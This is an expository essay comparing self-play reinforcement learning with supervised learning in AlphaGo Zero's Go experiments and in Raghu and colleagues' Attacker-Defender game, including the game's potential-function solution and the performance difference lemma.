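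Oren and colleagues refined that method to account for the uncertainty of each estimate. The target shifts less in response to a move's value when only a few visits support that value. In 9-by-9 Go, this added 107.8 Elo points on average over five training runs, and the lead grew to 277 when the network had an extra output that estimated the value of each move. The game, the program and the self-play procedure stayed the same, so the gains show how much depends on the way search results are converted into a target.

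Researchers disagree about how much search contributes to learning. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* examined MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game, and found search most useful during training, for computing targets and generating data. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* suggests that search contributes less. Its program trains only a value network and has no move target. The network's target in each position is the best value reachable in one move, according to the network itself.

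Looking one move ahead, that program scored 0.38 in 7-by-7 Hex and −0.09 in Connect Four against an AlphaZero player with 512 simulations, on a scale from −1 to 1. In Othello and 9-by-9 Go, it was weaker than MiniZero, an open-source AlphaZero program, with 200 simulations. But MiniZero became stronger when its search used the one-move program's value estimates instead of its own. Search may therefore matter less for learning good values than for choosing moves with them, at least in games of this size. The experiments did not include 19-by-19 Go or chess.

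Search results have also become training data outside board games. *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* (2026) applies the same loop of search and training to robots that rearrange objects. Its value target is the share of successful outcomes below each point in the search tree. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) turned records of game searches into written explanations and trained language models on them. One small model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 36.6. The search program did not change during this training, so the setup is closer to DeepMind's test on stored games than to self-play.

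Running the full loop on a language model is harder. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had difficulty improving a model repeatedly through its own tree search. It traces part of the problem to how ordinary tree search counts visits. Two branches may follow related lines of reasoning, but the search counts their visits separately and so explores much the same ideas again. In Go, different moves from the same position at least put a stone on different points.

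## What can be inferred when nobody knows the best move

The human moves that DeepMind used as training targets and test answers are believed to be good, but nobody has proved that they are. Raghu, Irpan and colleagues (2018) pointed this out in *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?*, where they compared the Go experiment with one of their own. They wrote that supervised learning in Go was "relative to a heuristic objective", whereas their own game has a formula for optimal play. They don't define the term, but the contrast makes clear that it means a training target that people have reason to think is good without having proved it optimal.

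AlphaGo Zero's search probabilities are also a heuristic target. Silver (2016) explains in the paper on the first AlphaGo that tree search can converge to the value under best play, but only as the number of simulations grows without limit. AlphaGo Zero stopped at 1,600 simulations and relied on a network's estimates. DeepMind therefore compared two heuristic targets, one that stayed fixed and one that improved during training.

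The winner of each finished game was the one exact piece of information in both training sets. The rules determine who won, but the result is only a rough guide to who was ahead earlier in the game.

### From a win to a better method

It is tempting to go straight from the self-play player's win to the conclusion that reinforcement learning is the better method. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

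1. The self-play player was stronger than the human-trained player.
2. The two differed only in their training method.
3. The human-trained network shows how well supervised learning can do in Go.
4. Other training runs would give the same result.

The self-play player was very likely stronger, since it led by about 500 Elo points and the ratings were based on games against several opponents. But the two players differed in much more than their training method.

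| | Human-trained network | Self-play network |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the target moves | amateurs on KGS | AlphaGo Zero's search |
| Form of the move target | one move | a share for every move |
| Quality of the target | fixed | improved during training |
| Games | about 160,000, if the set resembled that of 2016 | 4.9 million |
| Source of the positions | games between humans | the program's own games |
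| Weight on the game's result | 0.01 | 1 |
| Computing spent on making targets | none | about 1.4 trillion network evaluations (estimate) |
| Search settings tuned for such a network | none reported | yes |
| Initial learning rate | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Some of these differences are part of what people mean by reinforcement learning. A program that learns from its own games has to generate them, and its targets change as it improves. Other differences, such as the choice of amateurs as teachers, have nothing to do with the method.

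### Amateur teachers

DeepMind had professional games from GoKifu but used them only for testing. If the KGS set resembled the 2016 set, it included many handicap games, in which the stronger player starts behind and has a reason to try moves that work only if the opponent makes a mistake. A network trained to copy those moves gets no information that they depended on the opponent's mistakes.

Computer shogi (Japanese chess) offers some evidence that it matters whose games a program learns from. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (Igami, 2017) describes how Kunihito Hoki fitted the evaluation function of Bonanza, the 2006 computer shogi champion, to 50,000 official games between professionals. Earlier versions had also used 50,000 unofficial online games to cover some rare kinds of position, but Hoki found that these amateur games made Bonanza weaker and stopped using them.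 Nobody has published the same test for DeepMind's network, so the effect of learning from amateurs in Go is unknown.

### The number of games and the weight on results

If the KGS set was about as large as in 2016, the self-play network had about 30 times as many games to learn from as the supervised one. It trained on about 1.4 billion examples. Drawing that many from the 2016 training set of 28.4 million positions would repeat each position about 50 times. If self-play games were about as long as human ones, the self-play network trained on a typical position only once or twice.

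The shortage of human games probably had little effect on how well the human-trained network predicted moves. It predicted 62.0% of moves in the games it trained on and 60.4% in games it had not seen. The gap would be much larger if the network had mostly memorized its examples. More games of the same kind would probably have raised its accuracy by less than two percentage points.

The shortage of data was serious for predicting winners. Each game supplies about 184 positions but only one result, so the whole set holds about 160,000 independent results. To train the first AlphaGo's value network, DeepMind generated over 30 million self-play games and took one position from each. Anthony and colleagues judged that even in 9-by-9 Hex, a value network needs more than 100,000 independent examples to avoid severe overfitting, in which the network fits its training examples at the expense of new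 ones.

DeepMind gave results a low weight partly because it had few games. When it trained its four test designs on 2 million stored self-play games, it weighted moves and results equally "since more data was available".

Differences in value estimates could account for a good part of the difference in strength between the self-play and human-trained players. AlphaGo Zero's search judges new positions only by the network's value output. The first AlphaGo could also use rollouts, yet Silver reports that its rating fell from 2,890 to 2,416 when it searched without its value network. That 474-point loss can't be carried over to the 2017 comparison because it comes from an older program, but it shows that a player can lose a lot of strength through poor value estimates while its move probabilities stay the same. DeepMind could have tested this explanation by combining the human-trained network's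 move probabilities with the self-play network's value estimates in one search, but Silver and colleagues report no such player.

### One-move labels, computing and search settings

The form of the target probably explains less. In the Hex experiment that varied only the target's form, training networks to match the search's visit shares instead of its chosen move added about 50 Elo points, though those networks played without search and Hex is a smaller game than Go. Anthony and colleagues expected a further benefit when a network guides a search, because the search also uses the probabilities of moves that the teacher never chose. Records of human games cannot directly supply this kind of target, because they show only the one move a player made in each position.

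DeepMind gave both networks three days, but reinforcement learning used more computing. At about 184 moves a game, the 4.9 million self-play games contain some 900 million moves. With 1,600 simulations per move, the program evaluated positions about 1.4 trillion times, or roughly a thousand times for every training example. At 0.4 seconds a move, the games required more than 11 years of search time, so about 1,400 had to run at once to finish in three days. Resigned games were shorter, which would lower these estimates somewhat.

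A comparison with equal computing would have given the human-trained network more computing to use. Longer training alone would not have helped much, because the network's rating had levelled off after about 40 hours. A larger network might have helped, as might searching the KGS positions to produce better training targets. But the human-trained network also learned from games that contain a great deal of human thought, which DeepMind did not have to supply.

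The search settings may have favored the self-play network. DeepMind optimized them automatically to make AlphaGo Zero play as well as possible with a network from a preliminary self-play run. A network trained on human games spreads its probabilities across moves differently, so its best settings may differ too. The first AlphaGo rescaled the probabilities of its human-trained policy network before the search used them, and Anthony and colleagues tuned a similar rescaling for their Hex program. In their 2017 paper, Silver and colleagues describe no separate tuning for the human-trained player.

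Self-play produces training positions like those the player will meet in its own games, including ones that follow from its own errors, whereas human games cover the positions that humans reach. In Hex, Anthony and colleagues chose additional positions by letting the network itself play. One reason they gave was that these positions would resemble the ones the network meets in its own games.

The human-trained network is a single baseline. It learned from one collection of amateur games, with one move as the label for each position, and had hardly any training on game results. It therefore cannot show how well supervised learning can do in general, or settle whether imitating humans has a ceiling.

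### How many runs DeepMind made

Silver and colleagues report one human-trained network and, after some preliminary training, two full self-play runs, one for each network size. Training starts from random weights and draws its examples at random, so a repeated run would produce a somewhat different player. The many rating games accurately measure the difference between two particular players, but they don't measure this variation between runs. For the game they studied, Raghu and colleagues trained each reinforcement learning algorithm three times on each setting and plotted the lowest, average and highest results.

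A single pair of runs is weak evidence of the size of the gap between reinforcement learning and supervised learning. It is better evidence of the gap's direction, because a lead of about 500 points is hard to attribute to luck and the 40-block run also produced a very strong player from random weights. These runs don't show whether the result would hold in other games.

### AlphaGo Master as a second comparison

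AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master, whose training began with human games, by 89 games to 11. The score agrees well with the ratings from DeepMind's tournament, where a gap of 327 points predicts about 87 wins in 100. Because both programs used reinforcement learning, the match compares two ways of starting self-play training and does not test supervised learning on its own.

The amount of human data used to train Master is also less clear than the usual description suggests. In May 2017, Okun reported from a Go summit in Wuzhen, China, that David Silver had said the version then playing Ke Jie, the world's best player, learned entirely from the self-play games of earlier AlphaGo versions. Silver explained that AlphaGo had become so strong that its own games were the best data available.

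This is compatible with a human start if Master's initial weights came from training on human games and its later training used self-play games, or if the human influence came through the older versions, which had learned from human games. In either case, by the time Master was strong, it was no longer being trained mainly to predict human players' moves.

Master's human-designed features and rollouts could also have affected the result, as could its network size and training time, which Silver and colleagues don't report. The match shows that a program can learn without human moves and still become stronger than Master. To find out whether learning from human moves first did any harm, DeepMind would have had to train two otherwise identical programs, one initially trained on human moves and one started from random weights.

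### Three claims of different strength

People have drawn three conclusions from these experiments, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

AlphaGo Zero is convincing evidence that superhuman Go is possible without human games, and one example is enough to show that. The evidence is indirect, since the program beat other programs that had beaten the best humans, but its scores of 100–0 and 89–11 leave little room for doubt. DeepMind did supply the rules, the scoring system, the shape of the board and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change it. It left out even the standard rule of thumb against filling in one's own eyes (the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive), which all previous programs had used, according to Silver and colleagues.

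The evidence also supports the claim that self-play beat the supervised-learning baseline, for the network design, search and training time that DeepMind used. The exact margin and its causes remain uncertain.

The 2017 comparison cannot establish that self-play beats supervised learning in general, because it did not vary the teachers, the form of the labels or the game. Silver and colleagues' conclusion is narrower, since it compares reinforcement learning with training on human expert data. Support for the general claim has to come from other work, such as Raghu and colleagues' experiment with provably optimal labels.

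The lecture notes *AlphaGo* go further, concluding from the 100–0 match that human knowledge "may actually be harmful" in Go. But the loser of that match also had an older network design. Igami suspects that much of AlphaGo Zero's improvement over the original came from its larger network. If so, the improvement need not tell us anything about the value of human data. DeepMind found that two design changes each added about 600 points, which fits Igami's suspicion. The same-design baseline removes this objection, but not the ones about teachers, results and computing.

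### What training on human moves estimates

Igami's main subject is a different way to understand supervised training. Economists often use records of people's choices to infer how they make decisions. In a well-known 1987 study, John Rust fitted a model to Harold Zurcher's decisions about when to replace the engines of the city buses he looked after in Madison, Wisconsin. Igami argues that the first AlphaGo's policy network trained on human games is a model of the same general kind, with Go players in place of Zurcher.

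The softmax step that turns the network's scores y into move probabilities is known to economists as the logit formula:

Pr(move j in position s) = exp(y_j(s)) / Σ_k exp(y_k(s)).

Economists call the result of fitting a model to recorded choices an estimate of conditional choice probabilities, meaning how likely people in a given situation are to make each choice. The term also fits the move predictions of the human-trained network of 2017, because it was trained to predict recorded human moves.

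On this reading, the network's record accuracy on amateur moves means that it did its job very well, because a model of what amateurs do should predict the moves they make. The human's move becomes a heuristic objective only when someone uses it as a guide to winning.

Igami also points to assumptions that limit such a model. It pools players of different strengths and styles, so it describes a mixture rather than any one person. It ignores the clock, although people make more mistakes when short of time. Experts may also not consider some legal moves until new research shows that they work, and an accurate model of those experts would give such moves very little probability, however good they are. Correcting these assumptions would make the model more human, but not necessarily stronger.

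### Why disagreement with a human doesn't show who is right

The 20-block self-play network chose the professional's move in 49.0% of positions. Take 100 positions with 49 agreements, and suppose, generously, that every move both of them chose was optimal. The other 51 positions still allow very different conclusions:

| In the 51 disagreements | Network's optimal moves | Professional's optimal moves |
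|---|---|---|
| Both moves are always optimal | 100 | 100 |
| Only the network's move is optimal | 100 | 49 |
| Only the professional's move is optimal | 49 | 100 |

The accuracy figure is the same in every row. The real positions are presumably a mixture, including some where both players were wrong, and nobody can work out the proportions from the rate of agreement. The final result of the game isn't enough either, because it depends on many other moves.

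Even among networks trained on human games, the one that agreed more often with humans was not always stronger. In Silver's 2016 tests, a network that correctly predicted 55.8% of human moves on KGS won only 42% of its games against the standard network, which predicted 55.4%. Neither used search. The weaker network received 20 of the standard 48 input features, and the missing ones included whether a ladder would succeed. Perhaps such information rarely changes which move a human is likely to play but decides the game when it does.

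The blogger Gavin used the accuracy figures to argue that top professionals choose suboptimal moves at least half the time. Gavin reasoned that AlphaGo Zero plays far better than any human and would choose a different move in about half of all positions, so the human must be wrong in those. But some positions have several optimal moves, so a different move isn't necessarily a mistake. The superhuman player is also AlphaGo Zero with search, whereas DeepMind measured agreement using the network alone. Without search, even the 40-block network was rated only 3,055, nearly 700 points below the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. Gavin later acknowledged that the argument also wrongly treats a game as a set of independent moves.

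### Grading moves with a stronger program

One remedy is to have the full program, with search, grade both the human's moves and the network's. Its grades are better evidence because it is a stronger player, but they are still heuristic. A high rating means that a program's moves work well on average over whole games, and it doesn't guarantee that any single move is right.

Grading can also be circular. Using AlphaGo Zero's search to grade DeepMind's two networks would favor the self-play network from the start, because that network was trained to match the search. The search's biases and errors would count as correct. A different program that had learned in a similar way might share many of them.

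Grading a move by how far it lowers the program's estimated chance of winning is more useful than checking whether it matches the program's first choice, because two nearly equal moves then get nearly equal grades. But the estimate predicts the results of games between copies of the program, and the grades depend on the program's objective. Okun reports that AlphaGo won its first game against Ke Jie by only half a point, and that professionals thought it tended to play slackly when ahead. A program that maximizes points would give many of these slack moves low grades, while one that maximizes only its chance of winning might not.

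A program's evaluation of a move can be proved correct only where someone can check every reply, as with a forced capture or an endgame counted to the last point. Igami similarly concludes that a strategy that beats one opponent won't necessarily beat others, and that only an exact solution of the game could fully settle which strategy is better.

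## A comparison with provably optimal moves: the Attacker-Defender game

Raghu and colleagues used the Attacker-Defender game, which anyone can play perfectly with a little arithmetic. They trained one network by reinforcement learning and a second network of the same shape to pick provably optimal moves. The second network made more correct moves but won fewer games. In Go, the network that was better at predicting moves had learned from amateurs, so its weaker play could have been due to the quality of their moves. That can't explain the result here, because the second network learned from optimal moves.

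### The rules

The board is a ladder with levels from 0 to K and pieces on it. The attacker tries to get at least one piece to level K, and the defender tries to destroy every piece first. On each turn, the attacker divides the remaining pieces into two sets, A and B. The defender destroys one set, and every piece in the other moves up a level.

Both players see everything, and the game involves no chance and cannot end in a draw. It ends within K turns, because a piece that survives climbs one level every turn. The defender always has two options, while a Go player typically has a couple of hundred.

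In 1994, the mathematician Joel Spencer described this game as the tenure game, in which a department chair tries to get a colleague promoted to tenure and a dean tries to prevent it. It belongs to a family of games that dates back to 1973 work by Paul Erdős and John Selfridge.

The game is easiest to analyze when all pieces start at level 0. If the defender always destroys the larger set, at most half of the pieces survive each turn. With K = 4 and 15 pieces, no more than 7 survive the first turn, then 3, then 1, then none. With 16 pieces, the attacker can split them evenly every time, and after four turns one piece stands on level 4. In general, the defender can win from this start if there are fewer than 2^K pieces.

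### The potential function and why it works

Counting pieces is not enough once they stand on different levels, because one piece near the top can be more dangerous than several at the bottom. To find the right weights, suppose that the defender chooses by flipping a fair coin. A piece at level i must then survive K − i coin flips to reach the top, which happens with probability 2^−(K−i). Adding these probabilities for all the pieces gives the potential of a position S:

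φ(S) = Σ n_i · 2^−(K−i),

where n_i is the number of pieces at level i. For K = 4, a piece counts 1/16 at level 0, 1/8 at level 1, 1/4 at level 2, 1/2 at level 3 and 1 at the top. The potential is the average number of pieces that would reach the top against the coin-flipping defender, if play went on until every piece had either arrived or been destroyed.

If that average is below 1, then whatever the attacker does, some sequences of coin flips let no piece through. So the attacker has no strategy that always wins. In a finite game without chance, hidden information or draws, one player must have such a strategy, so the defender has one. Like the argument for the first player in Hex, this proves that a winning strategy exists without identifying it.

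The strategy turns out to be simple. The defender works out the potential of each set and destroys the one with the higher potential. A short proof shows that this wins whenever φ(S) is below 1:

1. Call the set with the higher potential A. The two potentials add up to φ(S), which is below 1, so φ(B) must be below 1/2.
2. The defender destroys A. Each piece in B moves up a level, which doubles its weight, so the new position has potential 2φ(B). This is again below 1.
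3. The potential therefore stays below 1 for the whole game. A single piece at level K would count 1 by itself, so no piece ever gets there.
4. After K turns at most, any piece still on the board would have reached level K. Since none has, the defender has destroyed them all.

If φ(S) is 1 or more, the attacker wins with correct play. Suppose no piece is at the top yet. The attacker goes through the pieces from the highest level to the lowest and adds up their weights. The weights are halves, quarters, eighths and so on, in descending order, so the running total reaches exactly 1/2 at some point. The pieces counted by then form one set, and the rest form the other, which also has a potential of at least 1/2. Whichever set survives, its potential doubles to at least 1. The attacker can repeat this every turn and so never runs out of pieces before one reaches the top.

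The game is therefore strongly solved for every K, and the oracle is a formula. A table would be impractical for large boards because there are too many positions. Raghu and colleagues show that the number of positions with a potential of exactly 1 grows roughly as 2 to a power between K²/4 and K²/2. For K = 20, that is between 10^30 and 10^60.

The formula is also linear, meaning each piece adds a fixed amount regardless of the other pieces. A network with no hidden layers could therefore play perfectly if training found the right weights.

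Small changes to the rules can make the game harder to solve exactly. *European tenure games* (2004) analyzes a version in which pieces that are not promoted return to the lowest level instead of leaving the board. A potential function gives an upper limit on how high the attacker can force a piece, but the known upper and lower limits differ slightly. When the game starts with 1,024 pieces, they are 15 and 13.

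### Terminal and fatal mistakes

Raghu and colleagues count a defender's move as correct if it destroys the set with the higher potential. Some incorrect moves lose the game and others make no difference, so the paper also defines two kinds of serious error. In both definitions, A is the set with the higher potential, or either set if the potentials are equal.

- A **terminal mistake** is destroying B when φ(A) ≥ 0.5 and φ(B) < 0.5.
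- A **fatal mistake** is a terminal mistake in a position where φ(A) + φ(B) < 1.

The threshold is 0.5 because the surviving set's potential doubles. After either mistake, the new potential is at least 1 and the attacker can force a win. Destroying A would have left it below 1. The mistakes differ in who was winning before the attacker split the pieces. In a fatal mistake, the defender loses a position it was already winning. In the other terminal mistakes, the attacker was winning but split the pieces badly, and the defender failed to take advantage.

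Four cases cover every split:

| Potentials of the two sets | What happens if the defender destroys B |
|---|---|
| Both below 0.5 | The defender is still winning |
| A at least 0.5, B below 0.5, total below 1 | Fatal mistake |
| A at least 0.5, B below 0.5, total 1 or more | Terminal mistake, but not a fatal one |
| Both at least 0.5 | The position is lost whichever set the defender destroys |

In the first case, move accuracy counts destroying B as incorrect, even though the move keeps the win and is therefore optimal by the usual definition. This disagreement with the formula is harmless, as is any disagreement in the last case, where every choice loses against perfect play.

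Three splits on a board with K = 4 show the differences:

| Pieces in A | φ(A) | Pieces in B | φ(B) | Potential after destroying A | Potential after destroying B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| levels 2, 2 and 0 | 0.5625 | levels 2 and 1 | 0.375 | 0.75 (won) | 1.125 (lost) |
| levels 2 and 0 | 0.3125 | level 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 (won) | 0.625 (won) |
| levels 3 and 2 | 0.75 | levels 2 and 0 | 0.3125 | 0.625 (won) | 1.5 (lost) |

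In the first split, the total is 0.9375 and the defender is winning. If the defender destroys B, the pieces in A move up to levels 3, 3 and 1. The attacker then puts one level-3 piece in each set, and whichever survives reaches level 4, so destroying B loses the game. If the defender destroys A instead, the remaining pieces move up to levels 3 and 2. If the attacker then separates them, the defender must destroy the piece on level 3, since letting it survive loses at once.

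The second split has a total of only 0.5625, and the defender keeps a winning position whether it destroys A or B. Destroying B still lowers its measured move accuracy.

In the third split, the pieces add up to 1.0625, so the attacker was winning and could have stayed ahead by putting the level-3 piece alone in one set. The split in the table instead lets the defender escape by destroying A. Destroying B is a terminal mistake, because the level-3 piece then reaches the top and the game ends immediately.

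A defender that starts from a potential below 1 can lose only if it makes a fatal mistake, because no other move takes the potential from below 1 to 1 or more. One fatal mistake is enough to lose against a perfect attacker, but a weaker attacker may let the defender regain a winning position before it makes another.

### How the two networks were trained

The defender's network takes 2(K + 1) inputs, the counts of pieces at each level in A and then in B. It has two fully connected hidden layers of 300 units each. For K = 15, there are 32 inputs and roughly 100,000 weights. Raghu and colleagues tried a few other sizes and found that width made little difference, but one or two hidden layers worked noticeably better than none.

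The researchers tested three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO, A2C and DQN, using OpenAI's public implementations. PPO and A2C are related to REINFORCE, the method the first AlphaGo used in self-play. DQN learns to estimate the reward each choice will bring and picks the one with the higher estimate.

In the basic experiments, the defender played against a scripted attacker. The attacker usually made the theoretically best split, with the potentials of sets A and B as close together as possible. Occasionally it used what the paper calls the disjoint support strategy, in which A and B occupy different levels and the weaker set gets about 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the total potential, chosen at random. This mix was meant to give the defender more varied positions.

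An uneven split can be riskier for the defender than an even one. If the total potential is 0.95 and the attacker splits it exactly evenly, each set has 0.475 and the defender can safely destroy either. A 40–60 split gives 0.38 and 0.57, and destroying the weaker set is a losing move. However, an uneven split makes it more obvious which set has the higher potential.

Raising the starting potential towards 1 makes the game harder by leaving less room for error. Raising K also makes it harder, because games last longer and the defender makes more choices for each win or loss it learns from. All three algorithms did worse as the game got harder. PPO mostly matched or beat DQN, and A2C was usually the worst.

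None of this training reliably produced the simple formula. Networks without hidden layers could have represented it exactly, but PPO and A2C struggled to train them on hard settings, while DQN did relatively well. Even the deeper networks sometimes failed a test that requires no arithmetic. They were given one set with a single piece and one empty set, and sometimes destroyed the empty set, more often at larger K. This would not lose the game if the piece was below level K − 1, but it shows that the networks had not learned the general rule.

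To compare reinforcement learning with supervised learning, Raghu and colleagues first trained a defender by reinforcement learning and saved every position from its games. They then trained a new network with the same architecture on those positions, using the set of higher potential as the correct answer for each, and had this supervised network play.

Both networks learn from the same positions, which removes one of the main differences between the networks in DeepMind's Go experiment. The supervised network also gets much more information, because it receives the right answer for every position, while the reinforcement learning network must infer from wins and losses which of its choices were good. If the supervised network had learned to classify every position correctly, it would never have lost from a winning start.

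The description of the comparison omits the name of the reinforcement learning algorithm, the number of runs and how long the supervised network trained. It also specifies no separate opponent, so the comparison presumably reused the scripted attacker from the basic experiments.

### More correct moves and fewer wins

The supervised network chose the set with the higher potential more often than the network trained by reinforcement learning. But it earned a lower average reward in every setting tested, and the gap grew with K. Since the game has no draws and the reward depends on winning, a lower average reward means fewer wins.

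These results appear only as curves, without percentages in the text, so they show which player did better on each measure more clearly than they show by how much. Accuracy was also measured on moves made during play. Since a defender's choice determines which pieces remain for the next turn, the two networks were probably tested on somewhat different positions.

The network trained by reinforcement learning, which won more often, also made terminal and fatal mistakes at a much lower rate than the supervised network, especially at large K. An earlier draft of the paper describes the supervised network's fatal mistakes increasing sharply as K rises, while its performance drops sharply. These rates, too, appear only in plots.

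Raghu and colleagues thought the supervised network probably did worse because it made more fatal mistakes, even though it made fewer mistakes overall. The count of fatal mistakes is weaker as independent confirmation than it may seem. Every loss from a winning start contains at least one fatal mistake, so a player that loses more games must make them in more games. The count does rule out the possibility that the supervised network lost despite playing just as well in decisive positions.

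The earlier draft also sorted mistakes by how far they were from the end of the game. The reinforcement learning network did better on the last couple of moves and in most earlier parts of the game. This is hard to reconcile with its lower overall accuracy, unless the rest of the game contained a large share of the moves or the breakdown measured something other than accuracy. The final version's discussion of the comparison does not include this analysis.

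How far to trust the result depends partly on how much these networks vary from one run to the next. Irpan (2018), a co-author of the study, reports in a blog post on deep reinforcement learning that 3 of 10 runs failed on a very simple task, balancing a pendulum, although only the random seed differed. He also cites research showing that even five seeds may be too few to establish a difference between algorithms. Raghu and colleagues made three runs on each setting, so their results are weak evidence for small differences. But the supervised network earned a lower reward at every difficulty setting, which makes a chance result less likely, and random variation in reinforcement learning would be more likely to produce failed runs than unexpected wins.

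The strength of the supervised baseline is a bigger uncertainty. The correct answer is a linear function of the input, so a network without hidden layers might have learned it almost perfectly from enough positions. Raghu and colleagues don't report such a test, and no other group appears to have repeated their comparison. The experiment shows that one network can be more accurate than another on exact labels and still win less, but not that supervised learning on exact labels must lead to this result.

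### Changing the opponent

A defender that wins against one attacker may do badly against another, even if the new attacker is weaker. Raghu and colleagues trained defenders against only the optimal attacker, then tested them against one that used only the disjoint support strategy. The defenders' performance dropped sharply. Irpan explains that a fixed attacker is in effect part of the environment, and the defender had learned to handle only that environment. A defender that followed the formula would have won from any winning start against either attacker.

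When the attacker and defender were separate networks that learned by playing each other, the defender performed noticeably better against the disjoint support attacker than when only the defender was trained. This was tested over eight random seeds, and the defender had never played a scripted attacker of that kind before. But the learned attacker lost to the learned defender on a board with K = 15 and a starting potential of 1.1, where the attacker can always win. An attacker trained separately had beaten the optimal defender from the same potential.

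Raghu and colleagues also designed a form of self-play in which one network plays both sides. The network learns only to judge which of two sets has the higher potential. As defender, it destroys that set. As attacker, it starts with a split between high and low pieces, judges which side has the higher potential, moves the dividing line into that side, and repeats until the two sides are nearly balanced. Unlike AlphaGo Zero's tree search, this search for a dividing line does not look ahead to later turns.

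They trained this network with DQN and tested it as a defender against the usual scripted attacker. It did clearly better than defenders trained against that same script. The method relies on a theorem about what good attacks look like, whereas AlphaGo Zero had to discover its strategy from the rules.

Irpan guesses that self-play works well because two players who learn at the same speed keep giving each other new problems. If one learns much faster, it can settle into exploiting the other's weaknesses. This is his intuition, and the experiments in the Attacker-Defender game don't test it directly.

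### How the experiment differs from AlphaGo Zero's

The two studies found the same reversal between move accuracy and winning, but they trained and tested their players in very different ways.

| | AlphaGo Zero comparison | Attacker-Defender comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised network's target | amateurs' moves | provably optimal moves |
| Supervised network's positions | human games | positions the other network had met |
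| What the reinforcement learning network learned from | search probabilities and game results | rewards from its games |
| Its opponent in training | the program itself | a scripted attacker, as far as the description shows |
| Search during play | yes | no |
| Network | 20 residual blocks | two hidden layers of 300 units |
| Options per turn | up to 362 | 2 |

The smaller experiment is easier to interpret in one respect because it did not use search. Its accuracy and wins both came from the same network choices, whereas DeepMind used search only when measuring playing strength.

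It also means the experiment provides little evidence about AlphaGo Zero's training method. A network that learns from rewards alone is closer to the first AlphaGo's policy network than to AlphaGo Zero's network, which learns to match the results of a search. The self-play defender, the paper's closest counterpart to AlphaGo Zero, was not part of the comparison with supervised learning.

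## Why more correct moves can bring fewer wins

A player can make more correct moves than a rival and still lose more games if more of its errors fall on turns that matter. Suppose a defender in the Attacker-Defender game makes ten choices per game. On four critical turns, the wrong choice turns a won position into a lost one. On the other six, both choices keep the win, but the reference lists only one of them as correct. The attacker is perfect, so a single critical error loses the game. Here are two invented players:

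| | Steady player | Selective player |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on the six harmless turns | 5% | 25% |
| Error rate on the four critical turns | 5% | 1% |
| Average errors per game | 0.5 | 1.54 |
| Move accuracy (reference: the listed moves) | 95% | about 85% |
| Chance of avoiding every critical error | 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81 | 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96 |

If errors on different turns are independent, the selective player makes three times as many errors as the steady player but loses only 4 games in 100, compared with 19. The gap widens in longer games. With the same accuracies over 25 turns, ten of them critical, the selective player loses 10 games in 100 and the steady player loses 40.

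Accuracy alone is a poor guide to results. A player that makes ten moves per game with 95% accuracy averages one error every two games. It loses half its games if each error falls on a critical turn in a different game, but none if all its errors fall on harmless turns.

### The performance difference lemma

A theorem called the performance difference lemma makes this exact. The gap between two players' average results equals the total cost of one player's moves, added up over the positions that this player reaches. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved it for tasks without a fixed end. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, credit them with it but note that earlier work had used it implicitly. For a game of at most T turns, it takes the form that Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When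 Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, use:

J(π*) − J(π) = Σ_t E[Q_t(s_t, π*) − Q_t(s_t, π)], for t = 1 to T.

In a win-or-lose game, J is a player's win rate against a fixed opponent. The player under study is π, and π* is a reference player, such as one that follows the formula. On turn t, π faces position s_t, and E averages over the games π plays. Q_t(s_t, π) is the chance of winning if π chooses the move on turn t and π* makes every later choice. Q_t(s_t, π*) is the chance if π* chooses the move on turn t as well. The second chance minus the first is how much π's move lowers the chance of winning.

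*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) derives this sum by having π hand the game over to the reference player after different numbers of turns. Suppose a game has three turns and the reference player alone wins 100 games out of 100. If π makes the first choice, the two together win 98. If π makes the first two choices, they win 90, and if π makes all three, it wins 88. The first turn loses 2 games, the second 8 and the third 2, for a total of 12. The position at each handover results from π's own choices, which is why the lemma uses those positions and not the reference player's.

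If the reference player is optimal against this opponent, no single move can raise the chance of winning above the reference player's. In the Attacker-Defender game, when a defender starts from a won position against a perfect attacker, a fatal mistake lowers the defender's chance of winning from 1 to 0, and no other move changes it. Against a weaker attacker, a fatal mistake lowers it by less than 1.

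### What a classification loss counts

Supervised training minimizes a classification loss. In its simplest form, this is the share of training positions in which the network's choice differs from the label. Every mismatch counts equally, however much it would reduce the chance of winning, and the average is taken over the training positions instead of the ones the network reaches in play. Networks usually train on −log p(label), which also depends on how much probability the label receives, but still not on how damaging a wrong choice would be.

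Many reinforcement learning algorithms come closer to the lemma. Kakade and Langford write the direction in which a basic method changes the network as

Σ_s d(s) Σ_a ∇π(a; s) Q(s, a),

where d(s) measures how often the player reaches position s, ∇π(a; s) is the change of weights that raises the probability of move a there, and Q(s, a) is the expected result if the player itself continues after a. If two moves have the same Q, raising one and lowering the other gains nothing, and the position drops out of the sum. Training therefore concentrates on positions that are common and where the choice matters. PPO and A2C, two of the three algorithms that Raghu and colleagues tested, work in roughly this way.

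Under this weighting, a position that the player rarely reaches hardly affects training, even if an optimal player would reach it often. In a two-state example from Kakade and Langford, learning in the more common state cuts the other state's share of the time from 20% to about one part in ten million, and progress stalls for a very long time.

### Harmless disagreements

Part of the reversal in the Attacker-Defender game comes from how Raghu and colleagues counted correct moves. They counted harmless disagreements with the formula as errors, although a defender's only non-optimal moves are terminal mistakes.

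The network trained by reinforcement learning made these mistakes at a much lower rate. If that rate is per move, the reinforcement learning network would be the more accurate of the two if every optimal move counted as correct. Its lower accuracy would then come entirely from optimal moves that differ from the formula's.

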